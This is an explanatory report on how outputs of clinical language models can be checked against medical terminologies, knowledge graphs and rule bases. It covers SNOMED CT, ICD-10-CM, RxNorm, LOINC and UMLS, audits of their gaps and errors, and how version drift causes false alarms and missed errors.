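# Checking clinical language model outputs against incomplete medical terminologies and rule bases

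## What is checked, and against what?

A clinical language model is a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate more text, that hospitals and software companies use for medical writing. These models draft visit notes and discharge summaries, propose diagnosis codes for records and bills, and answer questions from clinicians and patients. In some products, they also prepare drug and test orders for a clinician to sign. Their output is just as fluent when it is wrong. One way to catch errors is to compare the output with the coded lists, networks and rules that medicine already keeps for other purposes. These also have gaps and mistakes, so a mismatch may be due to an error in the model's output or a flaw in the reference.

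A plausible but false statement from a language model is usually called a hallucination. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) defines medical hallucination broadly, as "any instance in which a model generates misleading medical content". Physicians in the study marked up what models wrote about published case records, and one of the errors was an irregular pulse wrongly reported among a patient's emergency department findings. An irregular pulse is a real finding, so this error can be caught only by checking the patient's own chart, not a general list of medical concepts. A general source might expose errors about medicine at large, such as a diagnosis code that does not exist or a pair of drugs that nobody should take together.

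A checker is software that compares a model's output with a reference and returns a verdict. The reference may be a terminology (a curated list of coded medical concepts and their names), a knowledge graph (a network of medical entities joined by typed relations such as *treats* or *causes*), or a rule base (a set of if-then clinical rules such as drug-interaction warnings).

### The main terminologies

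SNOMED CT is the broadest terminology in use for clinical records, with concepts for findings, procedures, body structures and much else. Hao, Li and colleagues (2024) counted 370,014 concepts in the US edition of September 2023 in *Quantitatively assessing the impact of the quality of SNOMED CT subtype hierarchy*. SNOMED International owns the terminology and has 54 members, which are national agencies or government-endorsed bodies, according to its *Members* page. They maintain SNOMED CT so that different hospitals and specialties can record clinical data in the same way, then search and pool it. Besides names, it holds relations between concepts. The main one is the is-a relation, which links a concept to a broader one, such as viral pneumonia to pneumonia. Software can reason over these relations, which makes SNOMED CT an ontology as well as a terminology.

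ICD-10-CM is the list of diagnosis codes that healthcare providers in the United States use. The National Center for Health Statistics, part of the CDC, develops it from ICD-10, the World Health Organization's system for coding causes of death on death certificates. ICD-10-CM is designed to classify and count illness, so it often puts several distinct conditions under one code.

RxNorm gives standard names and identifiers to the drugs on the US market. The National Library of Medicine produces it so that pharmacy and hospital systems that spell the same drug differently can still exchange data. The library's *RxNorm Overview* shows five source spellings of a 250 mg naproxen tablet, all of which RxNorm gives the identifier 198013 and the name "Naproxen 250 MG Oral Tablet".

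LOINC does a similar job for laboratory tests, measurements and clinical documents. The Regenstrief Institute, a medical research organisation in Indiana, created it in 1994 and issues a new version every February and August. The institute's *LOINC version 2.83 enhances global health data exchange* (2026) reports that LOINC has more than 112,000 concepts, including new ones for hantavirus and Ebola virus testing.

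The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), also from the National Library of Medicine, combines other vocabularies, including SNOMED CT, RxNorm and LOINC, by grouping names that mean the same thing into concepts. The May 2026 release groups about 18 million names from 195 sources into 3.53 million concepts, according to the library's *UMLS 2026AA Release Available* (2026).

### What a terminology records

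All five were built to record, exchange and count data, not to judge whether a medical statement is true, and this limits what a checker can get from them. The limit is clearest in SNOMED CT, because its editors have written it down. The *Knowledge Representation* page of SNOMED International's editorial guide confines the terminology to what is necessarily true of a concept and excludes uncertain or probabilistic knowledge. The guide's example is myocardial infarction, or heart attack. SNOMED CT records that it is a disease, that its site is the heart muscle and that the associated tissue change is an infarct, an area of tissue that has died from lack of blood. The definition omits crushing chest pain, sweating, electrocardiogram changes and raised cardiac enzymes because they vary from patient to patient.

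Claims about treatment are not part of a medical term's definition. Aspirin helps many people who are having a heart attack but is dangerous for a few, so it cannot be part of what "myocardial infarction" means. RxNorm doesn't cover treatment either. Its relations connect a product to its ingredient, strength and dose form, so a checker can use them to find what is in a tablet but not what the tablet is for. RxNorm also lacks warnings about drug combinations, which are in commercial pharmacy software such as First Databank and Micromedex. The National Library of Medicine's *RxNorm* page explains that RxNorm links its names to the vocabularies of these products.

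Checking against a terminology can often catch a misused term but can rarely confirm that a treatment claim is right. Some UMLS vocabularies link drugs to conditions, but confirming more than a few treatment claims requires a knowledge graph with *treats* relations or a machine-readable clinical guideline.

### Four checks

The easiest thing to check is whether a code exists in the terminology. This check is worth running because language models do produce codes that have the right length and shape but identify nothing. The one complication is that codes can be retired, so the checker has to test whether a code is active in a particular release. The July 2026 edition of SNOMED CT deactivated eleven concepts for patients awaiting a procedure because, according to SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT July 2026 International Edition* (2026), they describe administrative situations and are therefore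 out of scope. The National Library of Medicine likewise retires an RxNorm identifier when its concept merges into another.

Checking whether the code matches the text is harder. In SNOMED CT, 22298006 is myocardial infarction and 74400008 is appendicitis. If a model writes about appendicitis and attaches 22298006, the code is real and active but seriously wrong. To catch the error, the checker has to compare meanings, which requires good coverage of synonyms and some judgement about how close a match must be. A code can also be accurate but too general to be useful, such as 64572001, "Disease", on a record of appendicitis. SNOMED International's *Concept Definition Issues* also warns that the strict logical meaning of a term may differ from the way clinicians in one place use it.

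The next check is whether the reference contains the relation that the model stated. "Appendicitis is an inflammation of the appendix" passes, because SNOMED CT gives the appendix as the finding site and inflammation as the tissue change. A checker can also accept statements that no single entry contains by chaining relations. According to SNOMED International's *Defining Characteristics*, every SNOMED CT concept except the topmost has at least one is-a relation to a parent, so the checker can follow these relations from a narrow concept to a broad one. "Appendicitis often raises the white blood cell count" is also true, but the checker will find no match for it, because SNOMED CT's editors leave out that sort of variable knowledge.

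The most demanding check is whether a rule forbids an action the model has proposed, such as starting a drug. The checker needs to know about the drug and the patient's other medicines, allergies, weight and kidney function, and it can only apply a rule that somebody has written.

### One sentence through the pipeline

Suppose a model drafts this line in a discharge note: "Continue warfarin; start naproxen 250 mg tablets for knee pain." Warfarin is a blood thinner, and taking it with naproxen, an anti-inflammatory painkiller, raises the risk of bleeding.

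The checker begins by extracting claims. A claim is one checkable statement, often in the form subject, relation, object. The line yields at least three claims: naproxen comes as a 250 mg oral tablet, naproxen treats knee pain, and naproxen is safe alongside warfarin. The last is only implied, because both drugs appear in one plan. A second language model often does the extraction, and it can make mistakes. If the software reads "continue" as "discontinue", the later checks test a claim that isn't in the original text.

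The next step is entity linking, which matches each phrase to a coded concept in the reference. "Naproxen 250 mg tablets" maps to RxNorm 198013. "Warfarin" has no strength listed, so it can map only to the ingredient, not to a particular product. "Knee pain" maps to a finding in SNOMED CT. A bad link is easy to miss because the checker then returns a sound verdict about the wrong drug.

After identifying the entities, the checker looks up the relation or rule. Interaction warnings usually apply to an ingredient or a whole class of drugs, while the note names a tablet. The checker has to link the tablet to naproxen, and naproxen to the anti-inflammatory class, to find the warning about taking it with warfarin. If either link is missing, the warning never appears, even though the rule exists.

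Each claim gets one of three verdicts. A claim is *supported* if the reference contains an entry that agrees with it, *contradicted* if the reference contains an entry incompatible with it, and *not covered* if the reference contains nothing that bears on it either way. Checking this one line against RxNorm, SNOMED CT and an interaction rule base produces all three verdicts.

| Claim | What the checker finds | Verdict |
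|---|---|---|
| Naproxen comes as a 250 mg oral tablet | An RxNorm entry for exactly that product | Supported |
| Naproxen treats knee pain | Both entities, with no relation between them | Not covered |
| Naproxen is safe alongside warfarin | A bleeding warning for warfarin with naproxen's drug class | Contradicted |

The table also shows that coverage, the share of claims or entities for which the reference has an entry, depends on which of the two is counted. All the entities in the line have entries, but only two of the three claims do, so a vendor could truthfully report coverage of either 100 or 67 per cent for the same sentence and references.

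Finally, a person or system has to act on the verdicts. The system may show the clinician a warning, hold the note back from signature, send the line to the model for rewriting, or pass it to a pharmacist. The right choice depends on whether the model invented the naproxen, which none of the references can show. If it did, the note needs correcting. If the physician prescribed both drugs, the note accurately records a risky order, and rewriting the sentence would hide the danger from the next reader.

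### Reading an empty result

"Not covered" is the awkward verdict, and designers of checkers can interpret it in two ways. Under a closed-world reading, anything missing from the reference is false, while under an open-world reading it is unknown.

Under the closed-world reading, the checker rejects "naproxen treats knee pain" because these references have no entry for it. This is a false alarm, a correct output flagged as wrong, since doctors often prescribe naproxen for joint pain. Under the open-world reading, the checker accepts the claim, perhaps with a note that nobody has verified it. But it would also accept "naproxen treats pneumonia", which has no entry either. That would be a missed error, a wrong output that the checker accepts. How often each mistake happens depends on how much the reference covers and how often the model is wrong.

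For some checks, the closed-world reading is correct. The published ICD-10-CM list defines the valid codes, so a code absent from the list in force is invalid. A drug's absence from RxNorm, however, does not show that the drug doesn't exist. The RxNorm Overview explains that a drug name is missing when none of the data sources supplied it. RxNorm also excludes dietary supplements, contrast media and medical devices.

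In drug interaction software, the entries are prohibitions. If no rule matches a pair of drugs, no warning appears, and a busy prescriber will tend to assume the pair is safe. This is also a closed-world reading, since it takes the absence of a recorded interaction to mean that there is none, but it leads to missed errors, whereas the naproxen example led to a false alarm. The type of error depends on whether the checker looks for an entry that would confirm the claim or one that would rule it out.

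### Five ways a reference falls short

An imperfect reference may return no result. It may also contain entries that are wrong, out of date, or correct for a different country.

- The concept may be missing. Until 1 October 2026, ICD-10-CM had no specific code for a past infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea. Revenue Cycle Advisor's *FY 2027 ICD-10 code sets released* (2026) lists the new one, Z86.17.
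- Both concepts may be present with no relation between them. In its September 2019 version SNOMED CT had an entry for phlebitis (inflammation of a vein) of the tibial vein and another for phlebitis of the anterior tibial vein, but did not record that the narrower condition is a kind of the broader one. Hao and colleagues found the link in place by September 2023. A checker running on the 2019 version would have returned "not covered" for a statement that is true on its face.
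- A relation may be wrong. Imagine a release that filed viral pneumonia under bacterial pneumonia. The checker would then support a model's claim that a patient with a viral infection has a bacterial one, and rules about antibiotics would apply to the wrong people. The example is invented, but Hao and colleagues worked from a set of real SNOMED CT is-a relations that a physician had judged inaccurate.
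- An entry may be out of date. ICD-10-CM used to have a single code for an adult body mass index of 19.9 or less. From October 2026, as Norwood's *New 2027 ICD-10 codes are out (effective Oct. 1)* shows, two codes replace it, one for 18.4 or less and one for 18.5 to 19.9. A checker with last year's list passes the deleted code and rejects both of the valid ones.
- The reference may differ from place to place. National bodies add their own concepts to SNOMED CT, and the National Library of Medicine's *March 2026 SNOMED CT US Edition Available for Download* (2026) reports 114 new ones specific to the United States in that release alone. A checker that holds only the international edition would treat a correct American code as an invention.

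## How many errors and gaps do clinical terminologies contain?

Nobody has a full count of the errors and gaps in clinical terminologies. The December 2025 international edition of SNOMED CT has over 378,000 concepts and 1.33 million relations, according to *A harmonized SNOMED Clinical Terms components quality assurance framework* (Lee, Minshall and Lau, 2026). Experts can't check that many, so auditors use software to flag entries that look wrong and ask experts to judge them, or often only a sample of them. These audits suggest that SNOMED CT lacks thousands of is-a relations. That is a small share of the terminology, but one bad relation can affect hundreds of thousands of patients' records.

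### How auditors find errors

SNOMED CT has one automatic safeguard, a program called a reasoner that compares the definitions editors write for each concept and works out which concepts are kinds of which others. Editors also mark each concept as fully defined if its definition is enough to tell it apart from similar concepts, or as primitive if it isn't. The reasoner never on its own places anything under a primitive concept, so a primitive concept can lack narrower concepts that plainly belong under it.

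*Leveraging logical definitions and lexical features to detect missing IS-A relations* (Abeysinghe, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) includes an example from SNOMED CT. In the March 2020 US edition, the concept for a neoplasm (an abnormal growth, benign or malignant) of the peripheral nerves of the abdomen was primitive, meaning not fully defined, and SNOMED CT did not list a malignant neoplasm of the same nerves as a kind of it. A year later, the editors had fully defined the concept and the relation was present.

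Their search starts by looking for irregularities in the hierarchy. If two broad concepts share descendants, one of those descendants should normally sit above all the others. "Neoplasm of abdomen" and "neoplasm of peripheral nerves of trunk" had three shared descendants at the top: a malignant growth of the abdominal nerves, a benign one, and the general concept that should have been above both. The September 2021 US edition contained 234,963 irregular fragments like this.

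Within each fragment, the software took pairs of unlinked concepts and checked whether one had a more specific definition than the other. It then compared the words in their names and their ancestors' names, and kept a pair only if the narrower concept had every word that the broader one had. After it discarded relations that others already implied, 982 candidates remained. Two experts reviewed 150 of them and agreed that 118 (79 per cent) were real omissions.

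Some of the rejected candidates came from errors already in SNOMED CT. The software proposed classifying accidental poisoning with fenoprofen, an anti-inflammatory painkiller, as a kind of accidental poisoning by an antirheumatic drug. Fenoprofen isn't an antirheumatic, but SNOMED CT already had "poisoning caused by antirheumatic" among the ancestors of fenoprofen poisoning, and both of the software's tests relied on those ancestors.

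Simpler audits find concepts with similar names and check whether their definitions match. In *Evaluating lexical similarity and modeling discrepancies in the procedure hierarchy* (2018), Agrawal drew 50 sets of procedures with similar names, reasoning that similar procedures should have similar definitions. Of the 146 concepts in these sets, 29 per cent had at least one inconsistency.

Machine learning can search more widely. A deep-learning model that used names, definitions and the hierarchy helped find 216 confirmed omissions in the September 2019 release. Other models are less dependable. Abeysinghe and colleagues tested a method based on the language model BERT on the NCI Thesaurus, a cancer terminology from the US National Cancer Institute. It classified 86 of their 100 suggested links between a narrower and a broader concept as correct. When they swapped the two concepts in each link,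 it still classified 69 as correct, so it often detected that two concepts were related without identifying which was broader.

Experts make the final judgment on errors and gaps, but they don't always agree. *Missing lateral relationships in top-level concepts of an ontology* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports that one reviewer judged that 113 biological processes in the NCI Thesaurus should have had a relation to some larger process. The head of the Thesaurus team accepted four of these. Yet by the June 2020 release, the study had prompted the editors to add this kind of relation to 129 concepts in the same group. Whether a relation is missing can depend on how the editors choose to model a subject, and that choice can change.

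### Why the yields are not error rates

The 79 per cent from Abeysinghe and colleagues is the share of suggestions that were correct, not the share of SNOMED CT, or of any part of it, that is wrong. Other audits do give error rates for concepts, but they examine areas where the auditors expected to find errors.

*Taxonomy-Based Approaches to Quality Assurance of Ontologies* (Halper, Perl and colleagues, 2017) surveys a family of such audits. The software groups concepts that have the same kinds of relations and share a top concept. A concept in several groups is complex and therefore easy to get wrong, while a very small group may be small because somebody defined its members oddly. Zheng and colleagues instead treated a suspiciously large group of concepts with hardly any relations as a sign of possible errors. The first three rows below come from the survey by Halper and colleagues.

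| Part of SNOMED CT | Why the concepts looked suspicious | Errors among suspicious concepts | Errors among other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specimens | In several groups at once | 55% | 29% |
| Bleeding | In several groups at once | 39% | 9% |
| Procedures | In a very small group | 15.4% | 8.8% |
| Eye and vision findings | In a large group with only one kind of relation | 43.75% | 25% |

The software is evidently good at finding concepts that are likely to contain errors, so the error rates for the concepts it flags as suspicious overstate how common errors are elsewhere. The rates for other concepts are a better guide to ordinary quality, but they range from 9 to 29 per cent. The researchers also chose which parts of the terminology to audit and differed in what they counted as errors.

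The eye audit comes closest to a real error rate because the reviewers drew random samples from both inside and outside the suspicious top area. The January 2018 release had 5,812 eye and vision findings, of which 1,301 were in the top area, where the only kind of relation was the site of the finding. The reviewers, one of them an ophthalmologist, checked 96 concepts from each part and found relations missing in 42 from the top area and 24 from outside it. Weighting those rates by the size of each part suggests that about 29 per cent of all the eye findings, or some 1,700 concepts, lacked at least one relation. This estimate can't be extended to the rest of SNOMED CT, since Zheng and colleagues chose eye findings for their unusually large top area.

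One of the 42 was "enophthalmos due to orbital tissue atrophy", a sunken eye caused by wasting of tissue in the eye socket. The name includes the cause, but the concept had no relation linking it to that cause. If a model wrote that the wasting caused the sunken eye, a checker that relied on relations would return "not covered". Zheng and colleagues never reported their findings to SNOMED International, but by January 2020 its editors had independently corrected 23 of the 42, which is decent evidence that the reviewers were right about those.

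Correcting errors doesn't necessarily reduce the total. Halper and colleagues repeated an audit of the specimen concepts in 2009 and found as many faulty concepts as in 2004, but the errors were different. Some of the editors' corrections had introduced new mistakes, and some newly added concepts also contained mistakes.

A minimum number of missing is-a relations is easier to estimate. Hao and colleagues report that one of their earlier searches, on the March 2022 release of SNOMED CT, produced 3,228 candidates, and an expert confirmed 89 of a random sample of 100. That implies the search found nearly 2,900 missing relations, well under one per cent of the roughly 512,000 is-a relations that SNOMED CT had in 2018. Other methods find different missing relations, so the true number is higher, but nobody knows by how much.

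### What one bad relation can do

Relations differ in importance, and counting them doesn't capture this. Hao and colleagues measured how much individual errors matter by testing them on real records. They pooled 812 missing is-a relations that experts had confirmed in six earlier audits, covering releases from September 2015 to March 2022. The editors had repaired 368 of these (45 per cent) by the September 2023 US edition. Of the rest, the researchers kept the 407 that concerned clinical findings or procedures. They also had 67 wrong relations, confirmed by a physician, of which 48 were still there.

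The records came from about 7 million people in the United States who had been tested for COVID-19 or diagnosed with it or another acute respiratory illness. They contained 567 million diagnosis entries, some in SNOMED CT and others in ICD-9-CM or ICD-10-CM. The researchers translated the ICD entries into SNOMED CT. For each relation, they ran a search such as "find every patient with arthritis of the knee", which returns patients with that diagnosis or any diagnosis below it in the hierarchy.

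Osteoarthritis is a common form of arthritis, but the September 2023 edition did not record osteoarthritis of the knee as a kind of arthritis of the knee. The search for arthritis of the knee therefore found 47,552 patients. Had the relation been recorded, it would have found 660,907. Its recall, the share of the right patients that a search finds, was 0.07.

Suppose a patient's chart has the code for osteoarthritis of the knee, and a model drafting a referral letter correctly writes, "She has arthritis of the knee." The checker links "arthritis of the knee" to its concept, then follows the is-a relations up from the diagnosis in the chart to look for that concept. The relations don't lead to it, so the checker returns "not covered". Under a closed-world reading, this becomes a false alarm, and the same could happen for any of the 613,355 patients whom the search missed.

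The missing relation mostly affects searches for nearby concepts. Hao and colleagues also calculated recall for every broader concept above arthritis of the knee, since those searches can miss patients too. Recall averaged 0.87 across these concepts and was 0.97 when they pooled the patients from all the searches. Osteoarthritis of the knee is evidently still linked to most of the broader concepts by other routes. A checker would probably accept a vague sentence about joint disease but reject a more precise one about arthritis of the knee.

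A wrong relation can make a search return patients who don't belong in the result. SNOMED CT listed dissection of a cerebral artery as a kind of dissecting aneurysm. A dissection of a cerebral artery is a tear in the wall of an artery in the brain that lets blood force the layers of the wall apart. It is a dissecting aneurysm only if the artery also bulges. A search for the aneurysm returned 345 patients, but would have returned five without the wrong relation. Precision, the share of returned patients who belong in the result, was 0.0145.

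If the chart records a dissection and the model writes "dissecting aneurysm of a cerebral artery", the model has added a bulge that nobody reported. The checker follows one is-a relation up from the dissection to the aneurysm and returns "supported". This missed error is worrying because the clinician sees a sentence that has apparently passed a check against the chart.

SNOMED CT also had some relations reversed. It listed toxic encephalopathy, a disturbance of the brain caused by a toxin, as a kind of toxic metabolic encephalopathy, but the experts considered the metabolic type narrower. A checker that uses this relation fails to support a model that correctly shortens "toxic metabolic encephalopathy" to "toxic encephalopathy", and it supports a model that adds "metabolic" without grounds.

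Hao and colleagues' examples vary greatly in their effect. A missing relation for joint lesions cut the recall of one search to 0.0013, while another, for unsteady walking, made a search miss only three of 33,249 patients. Sixteen of the 48 wrong relations could not be scored, because no patient had either diagnosis. The paper's main statistical result is that missing relations significantly reduce recall and wrong ones significantly reduce precision. This isn't very informative, because neither measure can exceed 1, so almost any error that affects a patient lowers it. The patient counts are more useful, because a hospital can use them to prioritize the errors that affect the largest number of its own patients.

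The study by Hao and colleagues has limits as evidence about checkers because they searched for single diagnoses rather than checking text written by a model. They also left out diagnoses that had no matching SNOMED CT concept, so the results don't show what happens when the concept is missing.

### Missing details and wrong details

The framework by Lee and colleagues gives a common way to describe all these faults. Earlier studies used 251 different terms for errors in SNOMED CT, many of them overlapping. The framework sorts errors by the part affected (concept, name, is-a relation or other relation) and by which of eight qualities it lacks: clarity, conciseness, consistency, correctness, completeness, currency, conformance to editorial rules or comprehensive coverage of the subject. It also separates errors of omission, where something is missing, from errors of commission, where something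 is present that shouldn't be.

SNOMED International's own records show errors of commission much better than they show omissions. Editors usually give a reason when they retire a concept, and the December 2025 edition has 38,888 concepts retired as duplicates, 32,800 as ambiguous and 2,545 as erroneous. Concepts that were never added have no such label. Editors also don't record reasons for retiring relations, so these figures can't show how often an is-a relation turned out to be wrong.

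Lee and colleagues tried the framework on 58 concepts for computed tomography (CT) scans that Canada had added to SNOMED CT. One author checked every name and relation and found at least one possible problem in 38 of the concepts. The problems were mostly incomplete or inconsistent names, missing relations and concepts wrongly marked as primitive, which stops the reasoner from finding narrower concepts. None was a plain factual error. One concept described a scan of the chest, abdomen, pelvis and cervical spine "with contrast", meaning with an injected dye, but only one of its four groups of relations included the dye. The test was small, and when all three authors separately classified ten of the problems, they agreed on only six.

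### Missing concepts

Researchers usually look for missing concepts by collecting terms from practice and trying to find a match for each one. The number of gaps they find depends heavily on the subject and the terminology.

SNOMED CT's coverage of rare diseases has improved considerably. Rath, Bellet and colleagues (2014), in *How to code rare diseases with international terminologies?*, found specific codes for 2,883 rare diseases in SNOMED CT and only 466 in ICD-10. They work for Orphanet, a reference service for rare diseases based in Paris. Orphanet and SNOMED International have since matched Orphanet's list of diseases to SNOMED CT. By 2025, 6,191 of the 6,527 diseases on the list, or 94.8 per cent, had an exact match, according to Lucano, Lagorce and colleagues (2026) in *The Orphanet Nomenclature and Classification of Rare Diseases for Improved Patient Recognition*. Orphanet has added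 an average of 123 diseases a year since 2020, so the matching has to continue.

ICD-10 has an exact code for only 6.4 per cent of rare diseases, and its successor ICD-11 for 14.7 per cent. ICD-10 has some code that can be used for 97.4 per cent of them, but that code usually covers other conditions too. A model could therefore name the wrong rare disease and still produce the expected code, and a checker that compared only the codes would miss the error.

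SNOMED CT covers everyday clinical language fairly well. *Developing a Thai User Interface Terminology for Systematized Nomenclature of Medicine* reports a full match for 85.5 per cent of frequent terms from Thai primary care and no match for 2 per cent, some of them specific to Thai culture. In *Developing a SNOMED CT–Based Value Set to Document Symptoms and Diagnoses*, which covers harm from medicines, 39 of 827 terms had no match. Such figures depend partly on judgement. Before the two people matching the terms discussed their differences, one had found no match for 3.2 per cent and the other for 7 per cent.

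Coverage is weaker outside symptoms and diagnoses. Schuler, Sedlmayr and Henke (*Assessing the Terminological Representation of Context Factors in Clinical Decision-Making*, 2026) looked up 189 factors that influence doctors' decisions, from the patient's circumstances to the way the hospital works. SNOMED CT had no suitable concept for 35 of them (18.5 per cent). It covered 70 of the 75 factors about patients but only 7 of the 14 about institutions. If a model explains a treatment choice by something about the hospital, a checker will often have no concept to link it to.

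A match can also be too broad to be much use. In *Real-World Applicability of Multiple International Terminology Systems in Oncology*, Jang, Park and colleagues (2026) tried to match 3,472 terms from a Korean cancer centre to SNOMED CT, and succeeded for at least 98.3 per cent of the terms in every category. Unlike Schuler and colleagues, they allowed combinations of concepts to express one term. Even so, more than 40 per cent of the imaging and radiotherapy terms had only a broader match, because SNOMED CT could not express details such as the imaging technique or the arrangement of the radiation fields. A checker limited to these concepts could confirm that a patient had radiotherapy but could not detect that the model had described the wrong fields.

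### Missing names and duplicate entries

A checker sometimes misses a concept that the terminology contains because the text uses a name the terminology doesn't list. *Hierarchical Retrieval with Out-Of-Vocabulary Queries* (2025) reports that only 15.1 per cent of 54,986 real searches in SNOMED CT's online browser matched a concept's recorded names. The other searches don't all point to missing concepts, since people mistype, abbreviate and search for things outside medicine. But a checker that relies on exact wording will miss many concepts that SNOMED CT contains.

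The UMLS also gives some synonyms separate identifiers. For example, "cardiac ultrasound" and "echocardiography" are the same test but have different identifiers. *Impact of Translation on Biomedical Information Extraction* tested two programs that link phrases to UMLS identifiers and had a physician review 100 apparent errors from each. In 24 cases for one program and 39 for the other, the program had chosen a true synonym with a different identifier. A checker that compares identifiers would flag these as mismatches, and a developer would wrongly blame the linking software. The physician reviewed only apparent errors, so these figures don't measure the share of all UMLS concepts that have duplicates.

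The UMLS can also merge different meanings into one concept. Auditors look for these errors by comparing the broad categories it assigns to each concept. *Logic-based assessment of the compatibility of UMLS ontology sources*, which used the first UMLS release of 2009, gives the example of globular actin, a protein that the UMLS classed both as a chemical and as a part of a cell. Such a conflict may mean that editors merged two meanings, but an expert has to decide.

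Evidence on LOINC is thinner. *Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes (LOINC®) Applied to Microbiology* describes how laboratories in Taiwan matched their tests to LOINC codes. Some tests had no suitable code, and under the project's guidelines, laboratories were to leave those tests uncoded temporarily. A checker would have no code to compare those results with, even if the model had copied them perfectly.

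The most relevant study for RxNorm, *Characterizing Treatment-Context Medication Evidence Across Clinic Notes and Structured EHR Medication History* (2026), took drug names from clinic notes and from the structured medication list in the same record system. It tried to match both sets to RxNorm through OMOP, a standard format for research on health records. Of the 5,172 distinct drug entries in the structured list, 99.6 per cent matched. Of the 2,124 distinct drug labels in the notes, only 30.9 per cent matched cleanly, although these accounted for 66.8 per cent of all mentions. The shortfall may come from the matching method as well as from RxNorm. Either way, a checker will perform far better in tests on structured medication lists than on free text, which is what clinical language models write.

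## What happens when versions change or hospitals code differently?

Each of these audits looked at a single release. In a hospital, the model, the checker and the patient's record often use different releases. This mismatch, called version drift, grows until someone updates whichever has fallen behind. It produces false alarms or missed errors, depending on which of the three is out of date. Coding differences between countries and hospitals cause the same mistakes, and updating doesn't remove those differences.

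### What a new release changes

SNOMED International publishes its international edition every month. The newest release on the National Library of Medicine (NLM) download page, *SNOMED CT International Edition* (2026), is the November one, dated 30 October. The US edition comes out only in March and September. According to NLM's *SNOMED CT United States Edition* (2026), the September edition adds 286 new American concepts to the international content of July 2026. Four more international releases had followed by November, so a concept added to the international edition in August will not reach American users until March 2027. NLM also updates RxNorm weekly, with a full release each month, and issues the UMLS twice a year.

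The main update to ICD-10-CM takes effect every 1 October. For October 2026, ACDIS's *ICD-10-CM code set for fiscal year 2027 released* and Norwood both count 190 new codes, 30 deleted and four revised. Physicians Practice's *New ICD-10 codes for fiscal year 2027 are out* (2026) reports that AAPC, an association of medical coders, counted 238 new, 21 deleted and four revised. A developer shouldn't rely on either count, since the official files include a table for converting old codes to new ones. The size of the update varies from year to year. The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2025) counted 487 new codes, 28 deleted and 38 revised for October 2025.

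A SNOMED CT release can change names and mappings as well as codes. In the July 2026 edition, SNOMED International added about 400 chromosome bands, retired 19 concepts from a branch called "Pathogeneses", and reviewed more than 100 concepts so that their formal names included "ethanol", with "alcohol" as the everyday term. It also revised the map from SNOMED CT to ICD-10, adding 84 concepts, updating 58 and retiring 54. A checker that uses this map could give a different result for the same sentence in July than in June.

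Some changes affect only the software. SNOMED CT raised its limit on the length of names from 255 characters to 4,096. The first longer names appeared in the August 2026 international edition, including one that lists every component of a children's vaccine against several diseases. A checker that cuts names off at 255 characters would fail to match the full names.

Concepts can also move within a terminology's hierarchy. SNOMED International's *2026 Early Visibility Release Notifications* announces that the December 2026 edition will revise the concepts for neuroendocrine neoplasms (tumours of hormone-producing cells) to fit the fifth edition of the World Health Organization's tumour classification. A concept can keep its identifier while the concepts above it change. A checker that only tests whether codes exist won't detect the change, but one that follows is-a relations may reach a different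 verdict.

### When the model is older than the checker

A hospital can update a checker by loading a new reference file, but that doesn't update what a model learned in training. A model that learned ICD-10-CM from text written before October 2026 may still produce the deleted code for a low body mass index. A checker with the new list flags that code, and the flag is correct if the bill is for a visit that November.

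Flagging an old code for a September visit would be a false alarm. Kzanow's *FY 2027 ICD-10-CM Update* (2026) explains that there is no grace period and that the date of service determines the right code for outpatient care. The discharge date determines the code for hospital stays, according to the *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Annual Update to the Medicare Code Editor (MCE)* (2026) from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. A patient admitted on 28 September and discharged on 2 October needs the new codes, while a patient discharged on 30 September needs the old ones. A checker has to know these dates before it can judge a code, and a model summarising several years of care may correctly use codes from several lists.

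A checker can also miss an outdated model's error if the old code is still valid but no longer the best choice. For example, C78.31, a new code for October 2026, covers cancer that has spread to the larynx. These cases previously shared a broader code with cancer that had spread to certain other parts of the airways. A model that learned the earlier list will keep choosing the broader code. If that code is still valid for the other sites, the checker will accept it, and the record will lose a detail the new code was meant to capture.

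### When the checker is older than the model

When the checker's code list is out of date, the usual result is a false alarm. If a model correctly produces C78.31 for a visit in November 2026 and the checker still has the previous year's list, it flags the code as nonexistent. The closed-world reading fails because the list isn't the one in force on the date of the visit. The alarm looks the same as one for an invented code, so a clinician might well replace the right code with a less precise one.

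Drift also affects claims without codes. Researchers and doctors can write about a new tumour classification long before it reaches a hospital's edition of SNOMED CT. A model that has learned the new classification may group two tumours correctly, but the checker finds no is-a relation between them and returns "not covered". SNOMED International's planned revision of neuroendocrine neoplasms leaves out pituitary tumours and two other types, which are still under review, so the mismatch could last longer for these tumours.

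An outdated checker also accepts deleted codes. Even a recent model can produce them, because its training text includes many years of records, coding manuals and web pages.

### When the record holds codes from several releases

Patients' records usually go back further than any one terminology release. Reflex sympathetic dystrophy, for example, is an older name for complex regional pain syndrome type I, which causes continuous pain out of proportion to any injury that triggered it. According to Find-A-Code's *Reflex sympathetic dystrophy of lower extremity 408662006*, SNOMED CT had a concept for the condition in the leg from July 2004 until January 2018, when it removed both that concept and its parent. MedGen's *Complex regional pain syndrome type 1* lists the older name as a synonym of a different concept, 734947007.

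Suppose a child's chart from 2016 contains the old code, and a model correctly writes that the child has a history of complex regional pain syndrome. The old concept is retired and has no active relations, so the checker can't connect it to the current one and returns "not covered". Under a closed-world reading, this result is a false alarm.

A treatment rule can miss errors when codes change. If it lists only current codes, it won't apply to a child whose chart has a retired code, and if it lists only the retired code, it won't apply to children diagnosed since the change. *Graph to graph* (Naeymi-Rad and Restivo) describes a case like this from PEDSNet, a research network of US children's hospitals. A conversion table pointed to a deprecated SNOMED CT code for reflex sympathetic dystrophy of the lower limb, and 886 children could have received the wrong care recommendation. The figure comes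 from IMO Health, which sells a competing way to convert diagnoses, and the article cites no paper for it. The underlying study is probably *Standardizing Clinical Diagnoses* (Burrows, Razzaghi and colleagues, 2020), which compared IMO's direct conversion to SNOMED CT with a route through billing codes.

This condition changed names because specialists changed how they defined it, and other terminologies have had to change too. *Revision process for the International statistical classification of diseases* describes how pain specialists proposed changes to the ICD-11 codes for the syndrome after a 2019 workshop. One code became a synonym of another, and the World Health Organization deprecated a third.

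Software can repair an old code by following a pointer from the retired concept to its replacement, but some retired concepts have no pointer. For example, the eleven "awaiting procedure" concepts that SNOMED International retired in July 2026 have none, so software that finds one of them in a chart can't look up what to use instead.

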